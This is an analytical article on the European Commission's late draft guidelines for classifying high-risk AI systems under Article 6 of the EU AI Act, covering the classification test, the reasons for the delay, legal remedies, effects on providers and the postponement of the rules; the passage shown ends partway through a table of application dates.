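# The European Commission's missed February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk AI

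## What the Commission had to deliver by 2 February 2026

The European Union's AI Act gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines explaining which AI systems count as high-risk. The Commission missed the deadline. It published a draft on 19 May, according to Duball in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. By then, EU legislators had provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk rules themselves.

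### The AI Act's risk classes

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet for facial images. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the next level down, only under strict requirements. The third level is subject to transparency rules, for instance where people might not realise that they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves the remaining systems, which pose little or no risk, largely unregulated.

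Most of the compliance work concerns high-risk systems. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists duties covering risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These fall mainly on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment before the first sale and monitor its performance afterwards. A deployer, an organisation that uses the system professionally, has fewer duties.

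A deployer or distributor takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, therefore warns deployers as well as developers to pay attention to which systems count as high-risk.

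### The Article 6 test

Article 6 of the Act sets that boundary. Providers apply it to their own systems, supervised by market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act's rules on AI systems.

Before a product can be classified as high-risk, it must qualify as an AI system under the Act, and its provider must define its intended purpose. The Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This excludes much software and automated decision-making. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so it excludes misuse, even when that misuse is foreseeable.

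The wording of the provision, which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, contains two routes into the high-risk class. The Annex I route concerns products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A system enters the class this way if it meets two conditions together:

- the system is itself such a product, or its provider intends it as a safety component of one; and
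- the safety law in question obliges the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, a check by someone other than the manufacturer, before it goes on the market.

A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or their property. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. EU legislators later conceded that the original definition was not clear enough for providers to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that AI used only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

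The Annex III route depends on what people use the system for, not on product law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Operating in one of these areas is therefore not enough to make a system high-risk. Typical cases are software that sorts CVs for recruiters and systems that score exams or assess loan applicants' creditworthiness.

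A system on the Annex III list can still escape the class. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies where the provider intends the system to do any one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a human has already done;
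- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews the matter;
- prepare the ground for an assessment that falls under one of the Annex III uses.

The exemption does not apply to a listed system that profiles people, which broadly means evaluating their personal characteristics or behaviour by automated means. Such a system is always high-risk. This probably removes much of the exemption's value in recruitment and lending, where many tools are designed to evaluate individuals. Filing job applications by vacancy looks like a narrow procedural task, but ranking applicants on their personal data looks like more than that, and software that does so would be ineligible anyway because it profiles them.

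The wording is less clear for systems that fall between those two examples. "Narrow", "preparatory" and "materially influencing" are matters of degree, and one product may do both filing and ranking. The four conditions appear to form a closed list, because Article 6(6) gives the Commission a separate power to add conditions, which it can use only with concrete and reliable evidence of Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. A provider whose harmless system meets none of the four conditions therefore has a weak claim to the exemption.

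A provider that claims the exemption from high-risk classification also takes on obligations under Article 6(4). It must document its assessment before marketing the system or putting it into service, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. The 2026 amendment reduced the information providers must register but kept the duty to document. A provider that gets the classification wrong will therefore have left a dated record of its reasoning, and Lewis Silkin cautions that providers cannot make this decision retroactively.

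### What Article 6(5) required

Article 6(5) was meant to make this test usable. It required the Commission to consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board (the AI Board), in which the member states are represented, and to issue guidelines on the practical implementation of Article 6 by 2 February 2026. The guidelines had to come with a comprehensive list of practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

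The examples were arguably the most valuable part. A list of high-risk systems alone would mostly have confirmed what Annex III already suggests. Examples of systems that are not high-risk give a provider something to compare a borderline product with, and they matter most for the exemption, whose conditions are very open to argument. It is unclear how "comprehensive" a list can be. In the draft it eventually published, the Commission wrote that its examples aim to cover all areas and uses but are not exhaustive, and that it may update them.

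Article 6(5) also refers to Article 96, the Act's general provision on guidelines. Article 96 requires the Commission to pay particular attention to smaller companies, local public authorities and the sectors the rules are most likely to affect, and to take account of the state of the art and relevant technical standards. So the guidelines were meant to go beyond legal commentary, and a small software firm without specialist lawyers should have been able to work from them.

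Under the original timetable, the rules for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. Guidelines published on time would have given providers six months to prepare in the first case and eighteen in the second. Six months would still have been short, because a provider cannot sensibly start on risk management, data governance and technical documentation until it knows whether it needs them, and in Lewis Silkin's view none of these can be put together quickly.

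Guidance in February mattered most to companies planning a launch or a major redesign in the second half of 2026. High-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 were to come under the rules only if their design changed significantly from that date on. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even if the design did not change.

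National authorities needed the time as well. Each would have to judge providers' classifications, and without a common text they could easily reach different results on the same product. Legislators wrote in the 2026 amendment, which also moved both application dates, that timely guidance helps companies comply and reduces the risk of member states interpreting the rules differently. The amendment added three paragraphs to Article 6 but left the deadline in paragraph 5 unchanged, so the Act still requires the Commission to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026.

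### What the guidelines did not include

Several other documents were due around the same time and are easily confused with the guidelines. The most prominent are harmonised standards, technical specifications that set out how to meet the requirements, for instance how to run a quality management system, once a provider knows that its system is high-risk. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, explains that the law presumes a system complies with the corresponding requirements if it conforms to a published harmonised standard. Guidelines do not have this legal effect. The standards were also late, but that delay was separate from the Commission's failure to deliver the guidelines on time.

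The Commission also owes guidelines on how to apply the high-risk requirements. Article 96 lists these separately and sets no date for them. The Commission limited its May draft to whether a system is high-risk, and announced that other guidelines would follow on the requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. Even if the Commission had met the February deadline, companies would have learned only whether they had to comply, and would still have had to wait for its view of how to do so.

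The third source of confusion is a template for post-market monitoring, which some of the coverage got wrong. Providers of high-risk systems must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform once in use. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the law firm's newsletter of 17 February, reported the missed deadline and added that the Article 6 guidance "was also expected to address post-market monitoring plans". The Act does not require the guidance to cover these plans, because Article 6(5) requires guidelines on the implementation of "this Article", and Article 6 deals only with classification.

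The monitoring plan belongs to Article 72. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* shows the old and new wording of its third paragraph together. The old wording suggests how the mistake arose, because it required the Commission to adopt a template for the plan, with a list of the elements to include, by 2 February 2026, the same day the guidelines were due. Unlike the guidelines, the template was to be an implementing act, which is binding secondary legislation, and the Commission would have had to put it through a committee of member-state representatives.

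The Commission thus had two deadlines on the same day. The same issue of the Simmons & Simmons newsletter lists the template separately, among the measures that the Commission reportedly did not expect to adopt in 2026. Legislators have since removed the Commission's power to adopt the template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

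### Guidelines without binding force

The Commission acknowledges in the draft that the Article 6 guidelines are not binding and that the final word on what the Act means belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission cannot use the guidelines to add or remove a condition of the exemption. It would need a delegated act, a formal legal measure that Parliament or the member states in the Council can block. Following the guidelines does not give a provider the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. Other legislation may still forbid the use of a system that the guidelines list as an example.

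The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they still carry weight. The best evidence is Article 80, which covers systems that a provider has declared exempt. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to doubt the claim, it must evaluate the system on the basis of the conditions in Article 6(3) "and the Commission guidelines", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 80*. An authority that disagrees with the provider can reclassify the system and order corrections, and the European Commission's *Article 80* notes that fines may follow. Article 80 requires regulators to use the guidelines only in disputes over the exemption, not when deciding whether something is a safety component under Annex I.

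The Commission writes the guidelines and also supervises some of the systems they cover. Its AI Office oversees many systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or corporate group, as well as AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. The office seems unlikely to depart from the Commission's reading without good reason. National bodies have also shown interest in the guidelines. Ten days after the draft came out, Malta's data protection regulator published a notice, IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which describes the draft as support for market surveillance authorities as well as for companies.

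A provider that reads Article 6 differently can act on its own reading. But it would have to defend that reading to the authority first, and the Court of Justice would consider the question only if the dispute went to litigation.

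## Why the guidelines were late

### From consultation to draft

The Commission began collecting material for the guidelines eight months before they were due. In its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* (2025), an English-only questionnaire open from 6 June to 18 July 2025, it invited interested parties to send practical examples of AI systems and point out what needed clarifying. It wanted the answers for both the Article 6 guidelines and later guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on responsibilities along the AI value chain. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened a consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* traces the later guidelines to Article 96(1)(a).

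When the consultation closed, the Commission had six and a half months left, and it was still gathering views from national governments in the last two months. On 3 December 2025 it presented the upcoming guidelines to the Council's working party on police matters, which discussed them again on 28 January. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Council of the EU, 2026), prepared by the Council's secretariat for the January meeting, reports that delegations in December insisted that the guidelines meet the operational needs of law enforcement and asked for sufficient time to review them. Some governments then sent written contributions, which reached the Commission at the beginning of January, about four weeks before the deadline.

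Also in December, the Commission promised the guidelines "in the course of 2026", a looser deadline than the date in the Act. On 21 January, *EU's guidelines for risky AI systems to see finalization delay* (Bertuzzi, 2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the Commission would miss 2 February and instead publish a draft for public consultation later in the month. MLex expected final adoption in March or April.

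Five days later Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general in the Commission department for digital policy, appeared before the European Parliament's civil liberties committee. Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that she told the committee businesses needed the guidance for legal certainty. She also spoke about technical standards, and commentators have since linked that remark to the delay.

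On 2 February a Commission spokesperson told the news outlet Euractiv that the Commission was still working through "significant feedback" and aimed to publish a draft before the end of the month. It missed that target too. *Europa heeft weer eens een deadline gemist*, a repost of Euractiv's follow-up on the Dutch trade site Recruitment Matters, quotes the Commission as saying the guidelines were "currently subject to a revised timeline". The Commission did not give a new date.

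The draft came out on 19 May, 106 days after the legal deadline. Its three documents have six pages on general principles, 13 on Annex I systems and 148 on Annex III systems, according to a count by the law firm Alston & Bird cited by Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor. About 20 of the 148 pages deal with the Article 6(3) exemption.

The Commission opened a consultation on the draft the same day. It first set a deadline of 23 June, then extended it to 23 July. On 18 June, the law firm Osborne Clarke was already advising clients of the new deadline in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

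### No sign of a final text

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the guidelines yet. *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the Commission's AI Act help desk, describes the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption and gives no adoption date. Secure Privacy, a vendor, wrote on 28 July that the Commission had committed to an end-of-2026 target. It did not identify a Commission document containing that commitment, so the target is best treated as reported rather than official.

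The Commission may also still have to consult the AI Board. In the general-principles part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), it said it would consult the Board again before adoption. The Board met on 18 November. Uuk's (2026) summary of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* lists topics including AI literacy, market surveillance and prohibited practices, but does not mention the guidelines. The Board's next meeting is due in early March 2027. The Commission could consult the Board's members in writing or through a subgroup before then, so it could still adopt the guidelines in December, the reported target, but the schedule looks tight.

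The 106 days therefore cover only the delay to the draft. Article 6(5) requires guidelines, and a text that the Commission labelled a draft and opened to changes is hard to count as final guidelines. On that reading, the Commission was still in breach ten months after the deadline.

### The volume of feedback

The Commission said feedback was the reason for the delay to the guidelines. Its spokesperson gave this explanation on 2 February, and the Commission repeated it when the second target slipped, adding that it had to respect its "internal procedures". CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarised the Euractiv report in *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*, which attributes the same explanation to Commission officials.

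The explanation is partly plausible. The Commission had asked for practical cases from eight very different areas and had to turn the replies into examples that would hold up in a dispute with a regulator. The length of the Annex III document suggests that this took a lot of work. The governments' contributions in January also came late enough to disrupt a text due on 2 February.

But the public consultation had ended in July, and the Commission could have foreseen a large response to an open questionnaire about a contested law. The Commission also chose when to seek feedback. It opened the consultation ten months after the Act entered into force, and the presentation at which police delegations asked for more time took place only two months before the deadline. The feedback explains why work remained in February, but not why the Commission had left so much of it until then.

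### A second consultation

Bertuzzi said the immediate reason there would be no final text on 2 February was an extra round of consultation. The Commission did later publish a draft for comment, which supports this explanation. The Act did not require that step, because Article 6(5) obliges the Commission to consult only the AI Board.

There was a reasonable case for the extra round, because respondents in 2025 had commented on the Commission's questions without seeing its answers. A company can say much more in response to a proposed example that classifies its product as high-risk than to an open request for cases.

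The consultation explains only the time between a draft and a final text, which MLex in January expected to be two or three months. To consult on a draft and still meet the deadline, the Commission would have had to publish the draft in the autumn of 2025. It published no draft then, or in January or February, and the consultation cannot be the reason.

### Priority for the amendments

Bertuzzi also linked the delays to the priority the Commission gave to its proposals for amending the AI Act. The published opening of this press report does not attribute the link to a named official. Simmons & Simmons described the missed deadline as closely linked to the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not say how.

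Work on amending the Act may have delayed the guidelines. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, so it was preparing them while it also needed to turn the consultation replies into draft guidelines. Both jobs needed people who knew the Act's high-risk chapter in detail. In the spring of 2026, the same experts would also have had to support the negotiations with Parliament and the Council. The draft guidelines appeared after those negotiations had produced a provisional agreement.

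The Commission may also have waited because guidelines on Article 6 could quickly go out of date if legislators changed the provisions they interpret. None of its officials gave this reason publicly. In its questionnaire on the May draft, the Commission noted that the draft takes account of changes to the classification rules under Article 6(1) and to the definition of a safety component. A final text published in February could not have reflected those changes, and the Commission would have had to revise it within months. This argument is much weaker for Annex III systems, which take up most of the draft.

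Competition with the amendments best explains the long gap between July 2025 and May 2026, but the evidence is circumstantial. This explanation is also incomplete, because the Commission was missing dates under the Act before it proposed any amendment. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models was due in May 2025 and appeared in July. Andrews notes that the Commission had delivered some other guidance only weeks before legal deadlines. A general shortage of capacity, which the amendments then made worse, would account for both the earlier delays and this one.

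### Whether missing standards could hold up the guidelines

At the hearing on 26 January, Nikolay told the committee that "these standards are not ready". She said this was why the Commission had used the omnibus to gain time to work on "either guidelines or specification or standards". She is the most senior named official to give an explanation, and she gave it on the record. Duball quotes part of it in his account of the delay.

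In the passage quoted, however, Nikolay was defending the proposal to postpone the high-risk rules, not explaining why the classification guidelines had missed their date. Her three alternatives also correspond closely to three ways of telling a provider how to comply. Harmonised standards are the normal way. Common specifications are the fallback already in the Act, under which the Commission sets binding technical requirements itself. The third is guidelines. A week earlier, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* had summarised a Euractiv report on Commission plans for non-binding guidance in case the standards remained unavailable. When Nikolay referred to guidelines, she may well have meant that fallback guidance or the guidelines on the high-risk requirements, not the classification guidelines.

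The missing standards are a weak explanation for the late Article 6 guidelines. A provider uses the standards only after classifying its system, and none of the conditions in Article 6 depends on whether the standards exist. For example, a standard on risk management would not change whether software that ranks job applicants is on the Annex III list or whether it profiles people.

The order of publication also suggests that the Commission did not need the Act's harmonised standards to draft its guidelines. According to the European Parliament's research service, the first standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had already published 167 pages of draft guidance on classification before any of the standards came out.

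Standards matter to one part of the Annex I test, the condition on third-party assessment, because some product-safety laws let manufacturers check their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Secure Privacy, citing Osborne Clarke, reports that such products can still meet the condition under the draft. But these are standards for the products themselves, such as lifts or machinery, not the missing AI standards. The lack of AI standards could have slowed the guidelines indirectly by taking up the same officials' time, but that would be another case of limited capacity.

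### What the law provides when the Commission misses a deadline

The AI Act sets no penalty for a breach of Article 6(5), and it does not delay the high-risk rules until the guidelines are published. The main legal remedy is an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in which the EU courts can declare an institution's inaction unlawful.

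The applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not "defined its position" within two months, the applicant has two more months to bring the case. A reply that work is in progress does not normally count as a position, so the spokesperson's reference to a revised timeline would probably not have blocked an action. If the applicant wins, the institution must comply with the judgment. The court cannot write the guidelines, and it does not impose a fine at this stage.

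A company almost certainly cannot sue the Commission over the delay under Article 265, which lets private parties complain only that an institution has failed to address to them an act "other than a recommendation or an opinion". The Article 6 guidelines are not binding, and the Commission does not address them to any particular company. A company could complain about the delay to the European Ombudsman, but the Ombudsman's findings do not bind the Commission.

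Member states and other EU institutions have wider rights to sue. The Treaty does not bar them from suing over non-binding acts, and they need not show that the failure affects them individually. The case law leaves some doubt about whether they could sue over missing guidelines. In *Chevalley* (1970), the Court of Justice held that the same acts can be challenged in an action for failure to act as in an action for annulment, which would normally exclude a text without legal effects. In *Parliament v Council* (1988), a case about the EU's committee procedures, it found no necessary link between the two actions. It gave the example of a draft budget, which Parliament could sue the Council for failing to present even though nobody could ask the Court to annul it. A government could rely on the later judgment and argue that Article 6(5) imposes a clear duty with a fixed date. It could also point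 to the role Article 80 gives the guidelines.

The closest precedent for the missed deadline is *Sweden v Commission* (2015). EU law on biocides required the Commission to adopt, by 13 December 2013, criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission argued that its proposed criteria had been criticised and that it needed to assess their impact first. The General Court, the lower of the two main EU courts, rejected this because the duty to act by that date was clear and unconditional. By the same logic, "significant feedback" would be a poor defence for missing the 2 February 2026 deadline. However, the Swedish case concerned binding rules, so it does not settle whether a court would hear a case about guidelines.

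There is no sign that anyone formally called on the Commission to act or took it to court. Neither Andrews in February nor Duball in May mentions either step, although a government could have sent such a call without publicity. The most likely applicants had little reason to sue. Many member states had themselves failed to designate the authorities that would enforce the Act, which made it awkward for them to criticise the Commission, as Recruitment Matters' repost points out. Parliament and the Council were negotiating a postponement of the rules that the guidelines were meant to explain.

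Legal action would also have been slow. If a government had called on the Commission on 3 February to act, it could not have gone to court before April, and the draft guidelines came out in May. In the biocides case, Sweden obtained its judgment two years after the Commission missed its deadline, and the Commission did not adopt the criteria until 2017.

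## What the delay did to legal certainty

No one appears to have sued over the missed deadline, so the argument centred on its practical effects. Critics complained above all about legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know in advance what a rule requires of them and from when. In February 2026, providers could not always tell whether a system was high-risk, which the Article 6 guidelines should have clarified. They also did not know when the high-risk rules would start to apply, because the Commission had proposed an amendment to postpone them.

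### Uncertainty about the dates

Laura Caroli, who advised one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, raised both problems, the uncertain dates and the missing guidelines. Andrews quotes her as saying that everybody was "scrambling" to work out when the amendment would pass and which deadlines would hold. She called the guidelines the "one thing that was fixed from the very beginning" and said of the Commission's failure to deliver them, "You're not giving clarity." She also thought the delay undermined confidence in the Act because it gave the impression that the Commission was more interested in amending the law than in meeting its requirements.

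Isabelle Roccia, managing director for Europe at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained in her column *A view from Brussels* of "no legal certainty" for developers, their customers and regulators. She was writing about when the rules would apply, not about how to classify a system, which was the subject of the missing guidelines.

At the time, a provider of an Annex III system faced three possible starting dates. The original date, 2 August 2026, would stand if the amendment failed or came too late. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that support such as standards and guidelines was available, and in December 2027 at the latest. Drafts in the Council and Parliament instead set a fixed date of 2 December 2027. According to a timeline that Roccia attributes to Parliament officials, companies might not know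 which date would apply until May at the earliest.

They had to wait for a binding answer until 27 July, when the amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force six days before the original date. Publishing the guidelines on time would not have shortened that wait. It could only have helped with classification, and how much depends heavily on the product.

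### Software that sorts job applications

Annex III lists AI used to recruit or select people, in particular to analyse and filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Applicant-ranking software was easy to classify in February because this use was on the list and the profiling ruled out the exemption.

Providers whose software only filed applications also had some guidance in the Act. Recital 53, in its explanatory preamble, gives examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. Software that converts CVs into uniform records or groups applications by vacancy fits these examples well.

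Borderline products were difficult to classify. Suppose a recruiter asks for a particular degree and five years' experience, and the software shows only the applicants who have both. It applies only the recruiter's criteria, yet it determines whom the recruiter considers. A provider could argue from the Act's text that this was a narrow procedural task, and a regulator could argue that it was not. It was also unclear whether having a human make the final decision helped the provider's case, or how to treat a product that combined filing with ranking.

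In the draft, the European Commission answered all three questions against the provider. Its high-risk examples include software that shortlists apprentices on pre-defined criteria such as qualifications or age. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". When several modules together influence a decision, the Commission assesses them as one system, so a filing module that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption when it is part of a ranking tool.

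The Commission exempts simpler tools that schedule interviews or check a candidate's professional accreditation against an official register. Software that sorts degrees into standard categories "without applying evaluative weight" may also be exempt.

It remains hard to tell which recruitment software is high-risk. The Commission exempts software that organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search, but classifies as high-risk a tool that searches CV databases and websites using the recruiter's criteria and then produces a shortlist. A searchable database with good filters does much the same thing. The Commission seems to be separating software that helps a recruiter search from software that selects candidates, but it does not explain where the boundary lies.

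It also cites the wrong part of Article 6(3) for the database. It describes the task as narrow and procedural, which is point (a), but refers to point (d), on preparatory tasks. This looks like a drafting error, but it could cause trouble if it remains in the final text, because a provider has to document its reasons for claiming the exemption.

### A legal research tool for lawyers

The Act was already fairly clear for this product. Annex III covers AI intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A law firm that represents a client is not a judicial authority and does not act for one, so in February a provider that sold only to such firms could be reasonably confident that its tool was not high-risk.

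The European Commission's draft confirms that tools intended for parties and their representatives are out of scope, because these people "are not acting 'on behalf of a judicial authority'". The three-and-a-half-month wait for a draft changed almost nothing for this provider.

Classification was less clear for a provider that also hoped to sell to courts, or that advertised its product to legal professionals in general. Under the Act, classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and in February a provider might have thought that excluding judicial use in its terms of service was enough. The general part of the Commission's draft is stricter. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the marketing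 promotes the excluded use. A provider of legal research software would therefore have to check its brochures and product demonstrations as well as its contracts.

The user's role in a case also matters. A court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, while an expert hired by a party is not. A lawyer sitting as an arbitrator is probably closer to a judge than to a party's representative for this purpose, because Annex III expressly includes dispute resolution outside the courts.

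If judges are among the intended users, the provider has to know which functions count as legal research, and the draft is inconsistent on this. In explaining the rule, the European Commission says that the listed use does not cover "the mere retrieval of information" and that advanced search tools generally fall outside it. But the Commission's examples of systems that are covered and exempt include a case-law database with keyword search, natural-language search and automatic summaries.

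The search tool is not high-risk under either reading, but the exemption's documentation and registration duties apply only to a provider that relies on it. The Commission is also unclear about summaries. In its database example, it accepts summaries of published decisions and search results, but elsewhere it says a system that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text is likely to be high-risk. It may have meant to distinguish general summaries from summaries that apply to the case before the judge, but providers have to work that out for themselves.

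### An AI component in a regulated product

In February, the product route left more questions unanswered. For example, AI that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel does not obviously perform a safety function. It might still count as a safety component, though, because its failure could cause bad combustion, which can produce carbon monoxide. The Act's original definition did not explain what a safety function was or how likely the danger had to be.

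The European Commission's draft gives the example of a combustion optimiser, which is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. AI that only learns a household's habits and adjusts the heating schedule is not a safety component if the worst result is discomfort or a higher bill. The risk of failure "must not just be a theoretical possibility". A manufacturer therefore has to examine how its product can fail, whatever purpose the manual gives for the AI. By the same reasoning, AI that times the closing of lift doors may be a safety component even if its maker intends it only to make the lift more efficient, while AI that recommends music in a connected toy is not.

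The condition on third-party assessment was harder to apply from the text alone where a product-safety law lets manufacturers check their own products if they apply harmonised standards. In February, such a manufacturer could reasonably have argued that the law does not "require" an outside check, because applying the standards is enough to avoid one.

In the draft, the European Commission rejects that argument, saying that the option of internal checks "does not affect the classification of an AI system as high-risk". It bases the classification on legislators' decision to subject the product to extra scrutiny before sale, and says a manufacturer should not be able to determine its own risk class by choosing a procedure. Toy makers had an indication of this before February, because Recital 15 of the Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in November 2025, contains the same interpretation. The Commission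 applies the same reasoning to machinery.

Guidelines in February would have helped providers most in this case, by explaining what they could not work out for themselves. But guidelines could not have fixed the unclear definition of a safety component. The European Union's legislators thought the wording risked making more systems high-risk than was justified, and they changed the law.

### The cost of guessing wrong

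A provider that wrongly treats its system as high-risk pays for work it does not need, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The provider of an interview scheduler might have started this work in February and then learned in May that the Commission considered its product exempt. Some of the work would improve the product anyway, but it could also delay a small company's launch or use up money meant for development.

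A provider that wrongly classifies a high-risk system as not high-risk can be fined once the high-risk rules apply. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's draft guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* warns that market surveillance authorities can penalise misclassification. Under Article 99 of the Act, a provider that breaches its high-risk obligations faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies, so one with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000.

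An honest mistake will often cost a provider less than these figures. Under Article 80, an authority that rejects a claimed exemption first gives the provider time to correct the system. The provider faces fines if it fails to do so, or if it misclassified the system to get around the rules. Even without a fine, it may have to rebuild a product that customers are already using, and it is difficult to add documentation and data governance afterwards.

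Compliance work costs money from the day it begins, while in February fines were at least six months away and likely to be postponed. This gave providers of borderline products a good reason to wait. If the amendment had failed, those that waited would have had very little time left to comply.

### How much harm the delay did

The complaint is therefore stronger for some products than for others. Providers of applicant-ranking software, or of research tools sold only to law firms, could apply the Act without the guidelines, and having them on time would have given these providers little more than reassurance. The Act was much harder to apply to tools that filter on a recruiter's criteria, or to products whose makers could choose between internal and outside checks.

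The delay could do harm even though the guidelines are not binding. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) says the draft does not change the law, but calls it the "most detailed indication to date" of how regulators are likely to classify systems in practice. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to consider revising their internal procedures for classifying AI uses to match the draft. Companies that follow this advice could have used the same information in February.

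Legal certainty concerns what people can know in advance, and companies have to design products and budget for compliance before the rules apply. The delay could therefore do harm even though nobody had to comply with a high-risk rule in February 2026, and nobody has to yet. For most providers, the later postponement of the rules to December 2027 or August 2028 replaced much of the preparation time they had lost.

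The size of the harm is unknown. Neither Caroli nor Roccia puts a figure on it. Lewis Silkin writes that the lack of final guidance and standards was making the August 2026 date "unrealistic for many businesses", but does not separate the effects of the two. In the recital that explains why compliance had become more burdensome than expected, the European Union's legislators blame late standards and late preparations by national authorities, and do not mention the Article 6 guidelines.

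None of this evidence isolates the effect of the delay. To measure it, researchers would need to compare how providers classified the same products before and after the draft came out. Even then the result would be hard to interpret, because legislators had provisionally agreed to the postponement by the time the draft appeared. Companies that expected another sixteen months may have put off classifying their Annex III systems for that reason alone.

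### What the draft left open

The draft gave providers the Commission's view, but that view is not yet final and can be contested. The Commission writes that the conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption "must be interpreted narrowly", because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. It also confirms that the four conditions are a closed list, which makes the test more predictable but keeps some low-risk systems in the high-risk class.

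Lawyers may disagree about whether the Commission's approach to regulated products is broad or narrow. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) calls classification under this route "deliberately narrow", noting that a system must meet two conditions together. That fairly describes the test as a whole, but the Commission reads the condition on third-party assessment broadly, to include products that a manufacturer may lawfully check without outside help.

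Legislators have since given that reading some support. The amended Article 43(3), in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, implies that a product can contain a high-risk AI system even if its manufacturer may choose internal checks. The manufacturer keeps that choice only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of those standards were still in development in October 2026, so for now the choice has little practical value.

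Other changes will require the Commission to revise the draft. The draft quotes a definition of a safety component that the amendment has replaced. It also uses machinery to illustrate the rule on internal checks, but legislators have moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of Annex I. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to AI in machinery, and that the Commission must write the relevant requirements into the machinery rules instead.

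The amendment has also made it unclear how the final guidelines should classify optimisation software whose failure could destroy a product without harming anyone. Under the revised definition, a component can still qualify if its failure endangers property. But the amendment excludes convenience and optimisation software unless its failure would endanger "health and safety", with no mention of property. In the May draft, the Commission treated danger to property as sufficient.

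## How the delay fed the dispute over postponing the high-risk rules

When the Commission missed its February deadline, it had already asked EU legislators to postpone the rules that the guidelines were meant to explain. Supporters of postponement could now cite the missing guidelines as another reason, but most of their arguments predated the missed deadline and were based on other delays.

### The Commission's proposal

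The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. In the accompanying memorandum, it wrote that consultations had revealed problems that could jeopardise the start of key provisions. Member states were late to designate national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that carry out third-party checks. Companies also lacked harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools.

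The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should apply only after it had adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, and a transition period had then passed. If it adopted no decision, or adopted one very late, the duties would start on a final date anyway.

| | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
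| Commission proposal | 6 months after the decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after the decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest |
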